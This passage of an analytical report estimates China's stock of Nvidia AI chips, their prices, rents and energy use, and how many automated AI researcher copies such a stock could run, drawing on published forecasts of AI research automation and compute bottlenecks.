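| 1% | 60,000 | 25,000 | 63,000 |
| 5% | 300,000 | 125,000 | 315,000 |
| 10% | 600,000 | 250,000 | 630,000 |
| 100% | 6 million | 2.5 million | 6.3 million |

Mainland China's stock at the end of 2025 equalled about 4.0 million H100s by bandwidth and 5.0 million by capacity. Even the 10% case would add only 6% to the bandwidth figure and 13% to the capacity figure.

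The order total probably overstates demand, because a company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has a good reason to ask for a million. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* puts a year's purchases of export-compliant chips at one million.

At least one buyer, the Shenzhen-listed company Tansun Technology, has disclosed an order. It said on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards (Kwon, 2026, *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*). It warned investors that shortages or foreign technology rules could delay or shrink the delivery.

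### Why a similar card sold badly in 2025

A year earlier, Chinese companies had shown little interest in the RTX 6000D (also called the RTX Pro 6000D), which performs about as well as the RTX Pro 5500 and was built to the same 1.4 TB/s limit. JPMorgan had expected Nvidia to make 1.5 million of them in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley had expected 2 million.

Buyers objected to the price of Nvidia's RTX6000D, which was about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) according to CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025), a Reuters report. In tests of samples, the card was slower than the RTX 5090, a gaming card that US rules ban from China but grey-market dealers sold for less than half the price. The big internet companies also hoped to get H20s and were waiting for a decision on the B30A, which Reuters expected to be up to six times as fast as an H20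 at twice the price.

The same week, the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies to stop testing the card and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had previously said they would buy tens of thousands.

The timing helps separate the card's merits from the effect of the ban. Analysts had forecast production in the millions, but before the ban companies planned to buy only tens of thousands. Most of that shortfall seems to be due to price and performance. The regulator's instruction then ended the remaining orders. However, officials had already summoned Tencent and ByteDance to explain their H20 purchases, so some buyers may have held back before the instruction came.

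By October 2026, companies were competing for the RTX Pro 5500, a nearly equivalent card at a price 60% higher, because their alternatives had worsened. Stan reports that hopes of buying better chips had faded and computing capacity was still scarce. Nvidia had discontinued the RTX 6000D by then, and Kwon reports that its price in China had doubled. The rush for the RTX Pro 5500 is therefore stronger evidence of a shortage in China than of the card's quality.

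Prices per unit of memory show the same change. Each H200 figure is one-eighth of the price of an eight-chip server, converted at seven yuan to the dollar, so it includes a share of the cost of the server's other parts.

| Chip and date | Price per chip | Per TB/s of bandwidth | Per GB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, grey market, September 2025 | under $3,500 | under $1,950 | under $110 |
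| H20, September 2025 | $10,000–12,000 | $2,500–3,000 | $104–125 |
| RTX 6000D, September 2025 | $7,000 | $5,000 | – |
| H200, late 2025 | about $36,000 | $7,400 | $250 |
| RTX Pro 5500, October 2026 | $11,400 | $8,200 | $136 |
| H200, October 2026 | about $107,000 | $22,000 | $760 |

In 2025 the RTX 6000D cost about twice as much per unit of bandwidth as the H20, so a company that wanted chips for decode was right to wait for H20s. The RTX Pro 5500 may sell for less than buyers would pay. TechRadar found one listed at $17,999 in November, but a single retail listing is a poor guide to bulk prices.

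### H200 prices in China

At the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China offered an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Servers with eight Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. These unofficial prices include a premium for getting the hardware past US or Chinese government restrictions.

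Beijing let in so few H200s that prices rose while some 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The American licences are understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside the mainland. Low H200 imports are thus a result of policy and don't necessarily indicate weak demand. The same caution applies to Nvidia's remark in November 2025, reported by investingLive (2025), that several "sizable purchases" in China had not materialised, which Nvidia attributed partly to geopolitics.

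Buyers pay almost three times as much per unit of bandwidth for an H200 as for an RTX Pro 5500, and more than five times as much per gigabyte of memory. Part of the premium is for having the chip now instead of in 2027. The H200 also has dedicated links and can train large models, which the RTX Pro 5500 does poorly. The companies that ordered the RTX Pro 5500 plan to use it mainly for inference.

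### What rental prices imply

Outside China, customers can choose between old and new chips, so rents there are a better guide to the chips' relative value. Rents fell for two years and then recovered. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year H100 contracts at $1.45–1.95 per hour in October 2025 and $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. H100s available without a contract sold out in February and were still sold out in April. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in May that rents had risen 20% in 2026 for the H100 and 15% for the A100 (Duprey 2026, *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*).

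In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The A100 is cheaper, but its price is less certain. StepFun's cost comparison used $0.75 an hour for the A800 in 2025, and adding Kress's 15% gives an estimate of about $0.86.

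Newer chips rent for several times as much as older ones. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 in late November, so a B300 rents for as much as three or four H100s. Advertised prices for wider groups of chips have a similar ratio. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 in November 2026 for chips launched since 2024 and $1.60 for a group from 2020 to 2023 that includes the A100 and H100.

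This ratio of three or four is a little above the B300's advantage in arithmetic speed (2.5) and bandwidth (2.4), and about equal to its advantage in memory capacity (3.5). It is far below the ratio of about 13 that Epoch AI's index implies for a B300 in an eight-chip server. The two ratios can differ because the index models long agent sessions, while rents reflect every use, including training and short chats. If the index is right, running agents on rented H100s costs three to four times as much as running them on B300s. Operators who still run agents on rented H100s probably can't get enough B300s.

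In StepFun's cost comparison, renting an H20 cost 40% as much as renting an H800. That is close to the 36% measured in large batches with DeepSeek's models, which suggests that the measurement wasn't peculiar to one deployment. Long agent sessions were less common when StepFun collected those prices, so the prices don't establish what an H20 is worth for research agents.

### Which chips train models and which run them

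Beijing's reported guidance is to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference. This makes technical sense because a faulty chip interrupts less work in a small inference group than in a large training run.

Job advertisements give some idea of which chips companies use. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) collected vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba for *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. One ByteDance vacancy is for an engineer to speed up its main inference system with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for serving models. ByteDance therefore still runs models on Nvidia chips. For another vacancy, ByteDance gives priority to applicants who have optimized inference, training or communication on chips from Huawei or Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer.

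Z.ai advertises an image model, GLM-Image, that it trained entirely on Chinese chips. The model has 16 billion weights, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than the largest Chinese models. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the first and most expensive stage of training.

A job advertisement shows that a company needs a skill, but not how many chips the new employee will look after. ByteDance's advertisements might look the same whether it ran a tenth of its inference on Chinese chips or most of it. The RTX Pro 5500 orders are better evidence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent want millions of these foreign cards for work that the Chinese government would like Chinese chips to do, presumably because they can't get enough good Chinese ones.

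The orders also don't show who will use the cards. Alibaba and ByteDance rent computing power to other companies, so some of the chips counted as theirs are available to smaller laboratories. Wu and colleagues found a Moonshot job advert for someone to buy cloud capacity. Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek were also hiring for data centres of their own.

Beijing's guidance reserves H200s for training. If owners follow it, counting imported H200s as capacity for running automated AI researchers would overstate the number of copies.

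### How long chips stay in service

IFP finds that companies have used each recent chip generation for leading training runs for about four years. It expected Hopper chips to remain relevant for such training throughout 2026, but thought Nvidia's faster release schedule would shorten this period for later generations.

The A100 has already lasted longer than that. In November 2025, Kress told analysts that A100s shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization" and credited better software, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt*. Nvidia launched the chip in 2020, so five years is more accurate. Kress was responding to the investor Michael Burry, who accuses large cloud companies of understating depreciation by assuming chips last too long.

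Burry and Kress could both be right. A chip can be in use all day and still earn much less than its owner planned, and Burry's complaint is about the chip's value in the accounts. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in long-lived chips. Rental prices partly support Kress. In Sarı's index, the median rent for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 two years later, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The listings vary from month to month, so part of either change may reflect a different mix of chips. Even so, customers were paying to rent chips at least seven years old.

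The number of China's chips that still work depends on the yearly failure rate. If 5% of chips fail each year without replacement, 81% of those bought in 2022 would still work after four years. At 10%, 66% would still work, which would reduce China's 319,000 A100s and A800s to about 210,000. These rates are illustrative, but they show that uncertainty about failure rates matters much more for the A100s than for the H20s, most of which are less than three years old. Owners can take spare parts from broken servers, which matters most for smuggled chips that Nvidia won't repair.

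### Electricity and space

Electricity costs alone are unlikely to make an owner retire a working chip. If electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, and the rest of the server and the cooling bring total power use to twice the chip's rated power, an A100 uses 8 cents of electricity an hour and rents for roughly 86 cents. An H100 uses 14 cents and rents for $2.74. Staff, buildings and repairs add to the cost, but rents would have to fall a long way before switching the chips off saved money.

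Energy per token varies more. The table applies Liu's formulas to groups of 32 chips, or to one 72-chip rack for the GB300, with sessions of 142,000 tokens and the same assumptions as the earlier comparisons. Energy is the chip's rated power divided by its output, and excludes power used by the rest of the server and by cooling.

| Chip | Rated power | Tokens/s per chip | Joules per token | Joules per token, sparse attention |
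|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 87 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| H100 | 700 W | 143 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| H20 | 400 W | 113 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| H200 | 700 W | 336 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 600 W | 64 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 720 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

An H20 uses almost twice as much energy per token as a GB300, and an A100 uses two to five times as much. Small groups are less efficient. An A100 in a group of 16 would need 10.5 joules per token with full attention, because so little memory is left for caches.

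By these formulas, a GB300 produces 1.1 to 1.6 times as many tokens per joule as an H200, but the real gap is probably wider. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the GB300 rack served roughly 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. The tests include prefill and the power of the whole system, and the H200's software may have been poorly tuned.

When a site has no more power available, its owner has a reason to replace older chips with ones that earn more from the same supply. Per kilowatt of rated chip power, A100s currently rent for about $2.15 an hour, H100s for $3.90 and B300s for $7.75, assuming a B300 draws as much power as a GB300. An American company that can get B300s but not more electricity should therefore replace its A100s first. The incentive is stronger for a company that mainly runs agents, since its gain per megawatt could be much larger than the difference in rents.

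Older chips also take up more floor space for the same work. On Epoch AI's index, the 72 chips in a GB300 rack can run as many agents as 1,800 H100s, which would fill 225 eight-chip servers, or about 56 racks at four servers per rack. An owner who is short of floor space has good reason to remove the old servers, but someone with cheap power and an empty building can still use the chips.

Owners in China have less reason to retire chips. In the calculation above, the RTX Pro 5500, the newest Nvidia card they can buy without a licence, uses about twice as much energy per token as an A100 and almost three times as much as an H20, so replacing either with it would make a power shortage worse. China's 1.5 million H20s draw a total of about 0.6 gigawatts at their rated power, or 1.2 gigawatts with servers and cooling, which is a modest load for the country's power grid.

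## From tokens per second to a number of researchers

A stock of chips can generate a certain number of tokens per second, and each automated researcher uses some of them. If the copies' caches fit in memory, then

copies = chips × share running agents × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

To compare copies with people, analysts also need to know how many tokens a model writes to do one day of a researcher's work.

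### How published estimates count copies

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the most detailed estimate. Dean expects the leading AI company to spend 6% of its computing power on running automated researchers in early 2027. That share equals 400,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but 800,000 in memory bandwidth, because Dean assumes custom chips with very fast memory. It can run 300,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion weights, each writing 230 tokens per second, which Dean puts at about 20 times the speed of human thought. Dean forecasts 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of 2027, with more chips and a smaller model of 2 trillion weights.

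These numbers follow from the chips' memory capacity and bandwidth. Each custom chip holds 17.8 TB and reads 720 TB/s. The weights take up 5 TB at 4 bits each and overhead takes 1.8 TB, which leaves about 11 TB for caches. A session of 20,000 tokens needs 25 GB of cache, so one chip holds 440 sessions. Generating one token for every session means reading all 16 TB of weights and caches, so each session gets 45 tokens per second. If ten chips serve only ten sessions, each session gets 1,350 tokens per second. A thousand chips can run 440,000 copies at the slower speed or 1,000 copies that are 30 times as fast. Dean's average lies in between, and groups of four chips with 300 sessions each reproduce it exactly.

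The calculation leaves out the chips' arithmetic speed. At two operations per weight per token, 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second need 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second, but 400,000 H100s peak at 0.8 × 10²¹ in 8 bits. Even if the custom chips calculate twice as fast in 4 bits, they would have to run at almost 90% of their peak. The error would be much larger for H20s, because about 720,000 of them have the memory bandwidth in Dean's budget but only 15% of the arithmetic speed the copies need.

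Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI used 44% of its chips, equivalent to 480,000 H100s, to run models around the time of GPT-5. At 5–30% of peak speed and 100–600 billion operations per token, those chips could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Combining this range with usage figures gives a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

The number of workers depends on how many tokens count as one workday. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's chips equivalent to 80 million workers. But on software tasks from the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour that a human would need. By that measure, the chips are equivalent to 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million,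 with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that the model can already do.

Milkweed's *Compute as People* derives a similar ratio from prices. On tasks that models already solve, about half an hour of an H100's time replaces an hour of expert labour. At that rate, an H100 running all day would replace six people working eight hours each, compared with about 15 in Epoch AI's estimate.

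Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the chips needed to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words per second. DeepSeek's figures support this estimate. If each chip produced as much output as in DeepSeek's public service, the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 could run about 290,000 copies at that speed, assuming short sessions and other chips to do the prefill. The number of copies is higher for larger models, because training compute grows with roughly the square of a model's size, while the compute needed to run it grows only in proportion to size.

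*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, estimates how fast the number of AI copies could grow, rather than how many could run. It estimates that computing power for inference grows 2.5-fold a year and that the cost of running a model of given quality falls tenfold a year, so the number of copies could grow 25-fold a year. An owner with a fixed stock of chips gets only the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, but part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware.

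| Estimate | Chips running models | Chips counted by | Tokens per copy or worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | 6% of the leading company's | memory bandwidth | 230 per second | 300,000 copies |
| Epoch AI | 44% of OpenAI's | arithmetic | 240,000 to 8 million per workday | 7 million workers |
| Eth and Davidson | all that trained the model | arithmetic | about 13 per second | hundreds of thousands of copies |
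| Forethought | 2.5 times as many each year | arithmetic | – | 25 times as many copies each year |

### One million H20s

In Liu's calculation, sixteen H20s can hold about 644 sessions of 8,192 tokens with a DeepSeek-size model in the expert layout. The same memory holds about 40 sessions of 128K (131,072) tokens, a more realistic length for a research agent. One million H20s form 62,500 groups of sixteen, so they could hold about 2.5 million of these longer sessions.

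At the chips' rated speeds, memory traffic and arithmetic would each take about 20.5 milliseconds per step, and each session would get up to 49 tokens per second. Real systems are slower. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a similar model to 111 test runs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. Before the fit, the model overestimated output fivefold on average. The best fit used 65% of peak arithmetic speed, 30% of rated bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. At those values, a step on the H20s would take about 73 milliseconds. Speculative decoding yields about 1.8 tokens per step on Ant Group's H20s, which would bring each session to about 25 tokens per second.

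Not all of the 2.5 million sessions would be researchers at work:

| Subtraction | Share left | Sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,500,000 |
| Prefill | 50% | 1,250,000 |
| Pauses for tools | 90% | 1,130,000 |
| Broken chips and repairs | 90% | 1,010,000 |
| Other users | 20% | 200,000 |

The 50% for prefill comes from the earlier estimate for agents with 99.2% of their input cached. With 95% cached, the final number drops to about 66,000.

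The 10% for pauses assumes that agents use quick tools, and that when an agent is waiting for a long training run, the operator moves its cache out of the chips' memory.

The share for other users is the least certain. Dean estimated that in late 2024 only 20% of China's AI computing power went to developing general-purpose AI, and expected this to reach 90% by the end of 2027 if the country merged its efforts. The table assumes that the whole 20% runs agents. That is too high if the same laboratories also need H20s for training, but a laboratory with other chips would probably keep its H20s for inference.

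Running around the clock at 25 tokens per second, 200,000 copies would write about 430 billion tokens a day. That equals the work of 54,000 to 540,000 people if we convert tokens to human work using METR's tasks, or 1.8 million people if we use the speed of human thought. For comparison, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. One copy in the example would write about twice that.

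### A100s, H800s and a larger model

A100s and H800s have less memory than H20s, so group size matters more for them. The next table applies Liu's formulas to one million chips of each type, assuming rated speeds and fully overlapped network delays. The A100s calculate with 8-bit integers.

| Chip | Chips per group | Sessions held | Tokens/s per session | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
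| H20 | 16 | 2.5 million | 49 | 120 million |
| H20 | 64 | 5.9 million | 21 | 120 million |
| H800 | 16 | 750,000 | 83 | 60 million |
| H800 | 64 | 4.1 million | 51 | 210 million |
| A100 | 16 | 750,000 | 51 | 40 million |
| A100 | 64 | 4.1 million | 31 | 130 million |

With larger groups, H20s hold more than twice as many sessions but generate no more text, because their arithmetic speed already limits them. H800s and A100s hold more sessions and also generate more text, and in groups of 64 the A100s generate slightly more than the H20s. Networks between older servers would reduce these gains. After the same subtractions as before, one million A100s or H800s would run about 61,000 copies in groups of 16 and 330,000 in groups of 64.

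A model ten times as large would have 6.7 trillion weights, a plausible size for a leading model in 2026. A forum commenter on *Reevaluating AI 2027* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has 10 trillion weights and Opus 4 about half that. If the model's depth and width both grow by the cube root of ten, the number of weights grows tenfold and the cache grows about 4.6-fold, to 43 GB for a session of 128K tokens.

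This model doesn't fit on 16 H20s, so this estimate uses groups of 160. The weights outside the experts would take about 180 GB, too much for one chip, so the operator would have to split them and the caches among the eight chips of each server. Each server would then have room for three sessions. One million H20s could hold 375,000 sessions, and the arithmetic for attention would limit each session to about 30 tokens per second. The usual subtractions leave about 30,000 copies. A server of A100s or H800s in a group of 160 couldn't hold one session. In a group of 320, each server could hold four sessions, or 500,000 per million chips.

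A model's cache design can matter more than its size for how many long sessions a chip can serve. Ant Group's 141 GB H20s each served over six times as many long sessions as in the worked example, even though they ran a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The extra memory explains only part of that difference.

### What two research projects cost

These calculations should be checked against research that models have actually done. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. One researcher worked with the model for a week, and usage cost about $100,000. For a similar sum, the model found a new attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher, working fully autonomously once another researcher had built the software around it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the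 HAWK work took about 60 hours with several agents. The researcher on that project, who wasn't a specialist in this branch of cryptography, gave occasional guidance on managing it.

Prices give a rough idea of how many copies that was. A developer guide by Noqta lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, and higher prices for Mythos Preview. If the agents had the same ratio of input to output as typical coding agents, with 95% of their input cached at a tenth of the normal price, $100,000 would buy about 195 million output tokens at Fable 5's prices, along with the input. Over 60 hours, that is enough for 36 copies at 25 tokens per second, and Mythos Preview's higher price would reduce the number. The HAWK project therefore probably used a few dozen copies or fewer.

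The same sum would rent about 600 H100s for 60 hours at October's price of $2.74 an hour. If half of that sum was profit, as Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI's models, the project needed about 300 H100s, or roughly eight per copy. The worked example has about one H20 per copy, before subtracting the chips other users need. Mythos Preview is probably much more expensive to run than a DeepSeek-size model, and Anthropic may also earn a margin larger than half. Either way, the example's 200,000 copies shouldn't be read as copies of the best model.

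By this measure, the 200,000 H20s (out of one million) that run agents could support 100 projects like HAWK at once if an H20 is valued by its arithmetic speed, or 800 if by its bandwidth. The owner would still need a model as good as Mythos Preview.

Cryptanalysis also suits such a stock unusually well, because testing an idea takes little compute. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack extends well-known tools without fundamentally new mathematics, and its code breaks a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours. AI researchers, by contrast, often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

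### Experiments as the bottleneck

The main objection to counting copies is that a shortage of computing power for experiments may limit research long before a shortage of researchers does. Dean's forecast allows for this by raising the share of the company's computing power used for experiments from 14% in early 2027 to 35% at the end of the year, while the share used to run AI researchers stays at 6%. Dean argues that a larger share for researchers would provide abundant research labour but leave too little computing power for experiments.

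Dean's shares give each copy 3.3 H100s for experiments in early 2027 and 8.8 at the end of the year. The copies in the H20 example write at most a tenth as fast as Dean's. If their need for experiments is proportionally lower, 200,000 of them still need the arithmetic capacity of 70,000 to 100,000 H100s. An owner with only H20s would need 470,000 to 680,000 of them for experiments, two to three times the number running the copies.

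A small experiment, such as training a model of 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, eight H800s would finish in about 10 hours and eight H20s in almost three days. In runs on many more chips, the H800's slower links would narrow that gap somewhat.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a mathematical version of the objection, which it attributes to Epoch AI. The pace of progress Y depends on computing power for experiments K and research labour L:

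Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight given to computing power, which Forethought sets to one half, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace it. If ρ is negative, the two inputs complement each other, and the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ) times today's, however many researchers a laboratory adds. Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace. The ceiling rises to 32 times if ρ is −0.2, and to about 1,000 times if it is −0.1.

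The formula also shows whether an extra chip is worth more running copies or running experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 100 times today's research labour but the same computing power for experiments. At a ρ of −0.4, doubling the number of copies speeds up progress by 9%, while doubling the experimental computing power speeds it up by 80%. At −0.2, the gains are 21% and 63%. In both cases the laboratory should want more arithmetic capacity for experiments, which H20s provide poorly.

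Forethought replies that estimates from factories are weak evidence about AI research. In the factory data, the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while a large population of AI researchers would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Better researchers could choose more useful experiments, stop failing experiments early and work on software that needs no large training runs.

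Experiments can also come to need less computing power. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Forethought points out that progress in algorithms didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the number of experiments near the size of the largest models fell as training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This counts against the possible objection that only experiments of that size matter and their number doesn't rise.

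That is the best evidence for the reply, but it comes from a period when the total supply of chips grew very quickly, so it can't show how far progress would continue on a fixed stock. The survey is even weaker evidence, since its eight respondents were guessing about a situation none of them had seen. The mathematical form of the objection also has a weakness, because its key number comes from factories.

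A comment on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* questions the model's assumption about today's balance between labour and computing power, since computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers. The commenter imagines a world with today's chips and only one slow researcher. That researcher could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would barely help, which is absurd. If laboratories are short of researchers now, extra copies of an AI researcher are worth more than the formula implies.

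Forethought's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that experiments hold back progress mainly in its later stages. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year. Most of its replies depend on researchers who are unusually good or unusually fast, so they apply less to an owner of older chips running a second-rate model at 25 tokens per second than to a company with the best model and the newest racks.

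### Why copies are not interchangeable

The quality of a copy depends on which weights the owner has. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their best models, so the owner of a Chinese stockpile has to use an open model or one of its own. In May 2026, Epoch AI rated Kimi K2.6 the most capable open model, about as good as GPT-5 from nine months earlier. Chinese companies have released better models since, but the best open models are still months behind the best closed ones.

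The 13-fold annual fall in cost reported by Epoch AI can be used to convert such a lag into a number of copies. If the holder of a newer model uses nine months of progress only to lower the cost of running a model of the same quality, it can run about seven times as many copies on the same chips. This comparison works only for tasks that both models can do, because extra copies of the older model may not help with a task it can't do at all.

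Eth and Davidson warn that the first AI systems able to do all of a researcher's work might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to remove this handicap within months or a few years.

Speed matters because some work has to be done in order. A 10-million-token chain of reasoning takes 4.6 days at 25 tokens per second and 12 hours at Dean's 230. Ant Group's tests suggest that H20s can come close to Dean's speed if each copy has its own eight-chip server, but one million chips make only 125,000 such servers, before any subtractions.

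Each extra copy also adds less when many work at the same time. Parallel researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same result, which Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the "stepping on toes" effect. If useful output grew with the square root of the number of copies, a hundred times as many copies would produce ten times as much. The true exponent for AI agents is unknown. Engineers at Anthropic found that running agents in parallel was useful for fixing several bugs at once and for assigning specialised jobs to different agents. A large software project has many such separate tasks, but a single hard problem in training methods may have few.

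### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how much each assumption can change the result for one million H20s. The assumptions in the first two rows affect how many human researchers the copies replace, and they overlap with each other. The row on model quality compares copies at equal quality, and the assumptions in the other rows affect the number of copies.

| Assumption | Range | Largest change in the result |
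|---|---|---|
| Model thinking per second of expert thought | one second to thousands | 1,000-fold or more |
| Tokens per human workday | 240,000 to 8 million | 33-fold |
| Length of a session | 8K to 128K tokens | 16-fold |
| Share of chips running agents | 6% to 90% | 15-fold |
| Measure used to convert H20s to H100s | arithmetic or bandwidth | 8-fold |
| Quality of the owner's model | current or nine months behind | 7-fold |
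| Size of the model | 671 billion or 6.7 trillion weights | 7-fold |
| Share of input already in the cache | 95% to 99.2% | 3-fold |
| Chips per group | 16 or 64 | 2-fold in sessions, none in total output |
| Chips broken or under repair | 5% to 20% | 1.2-fold |
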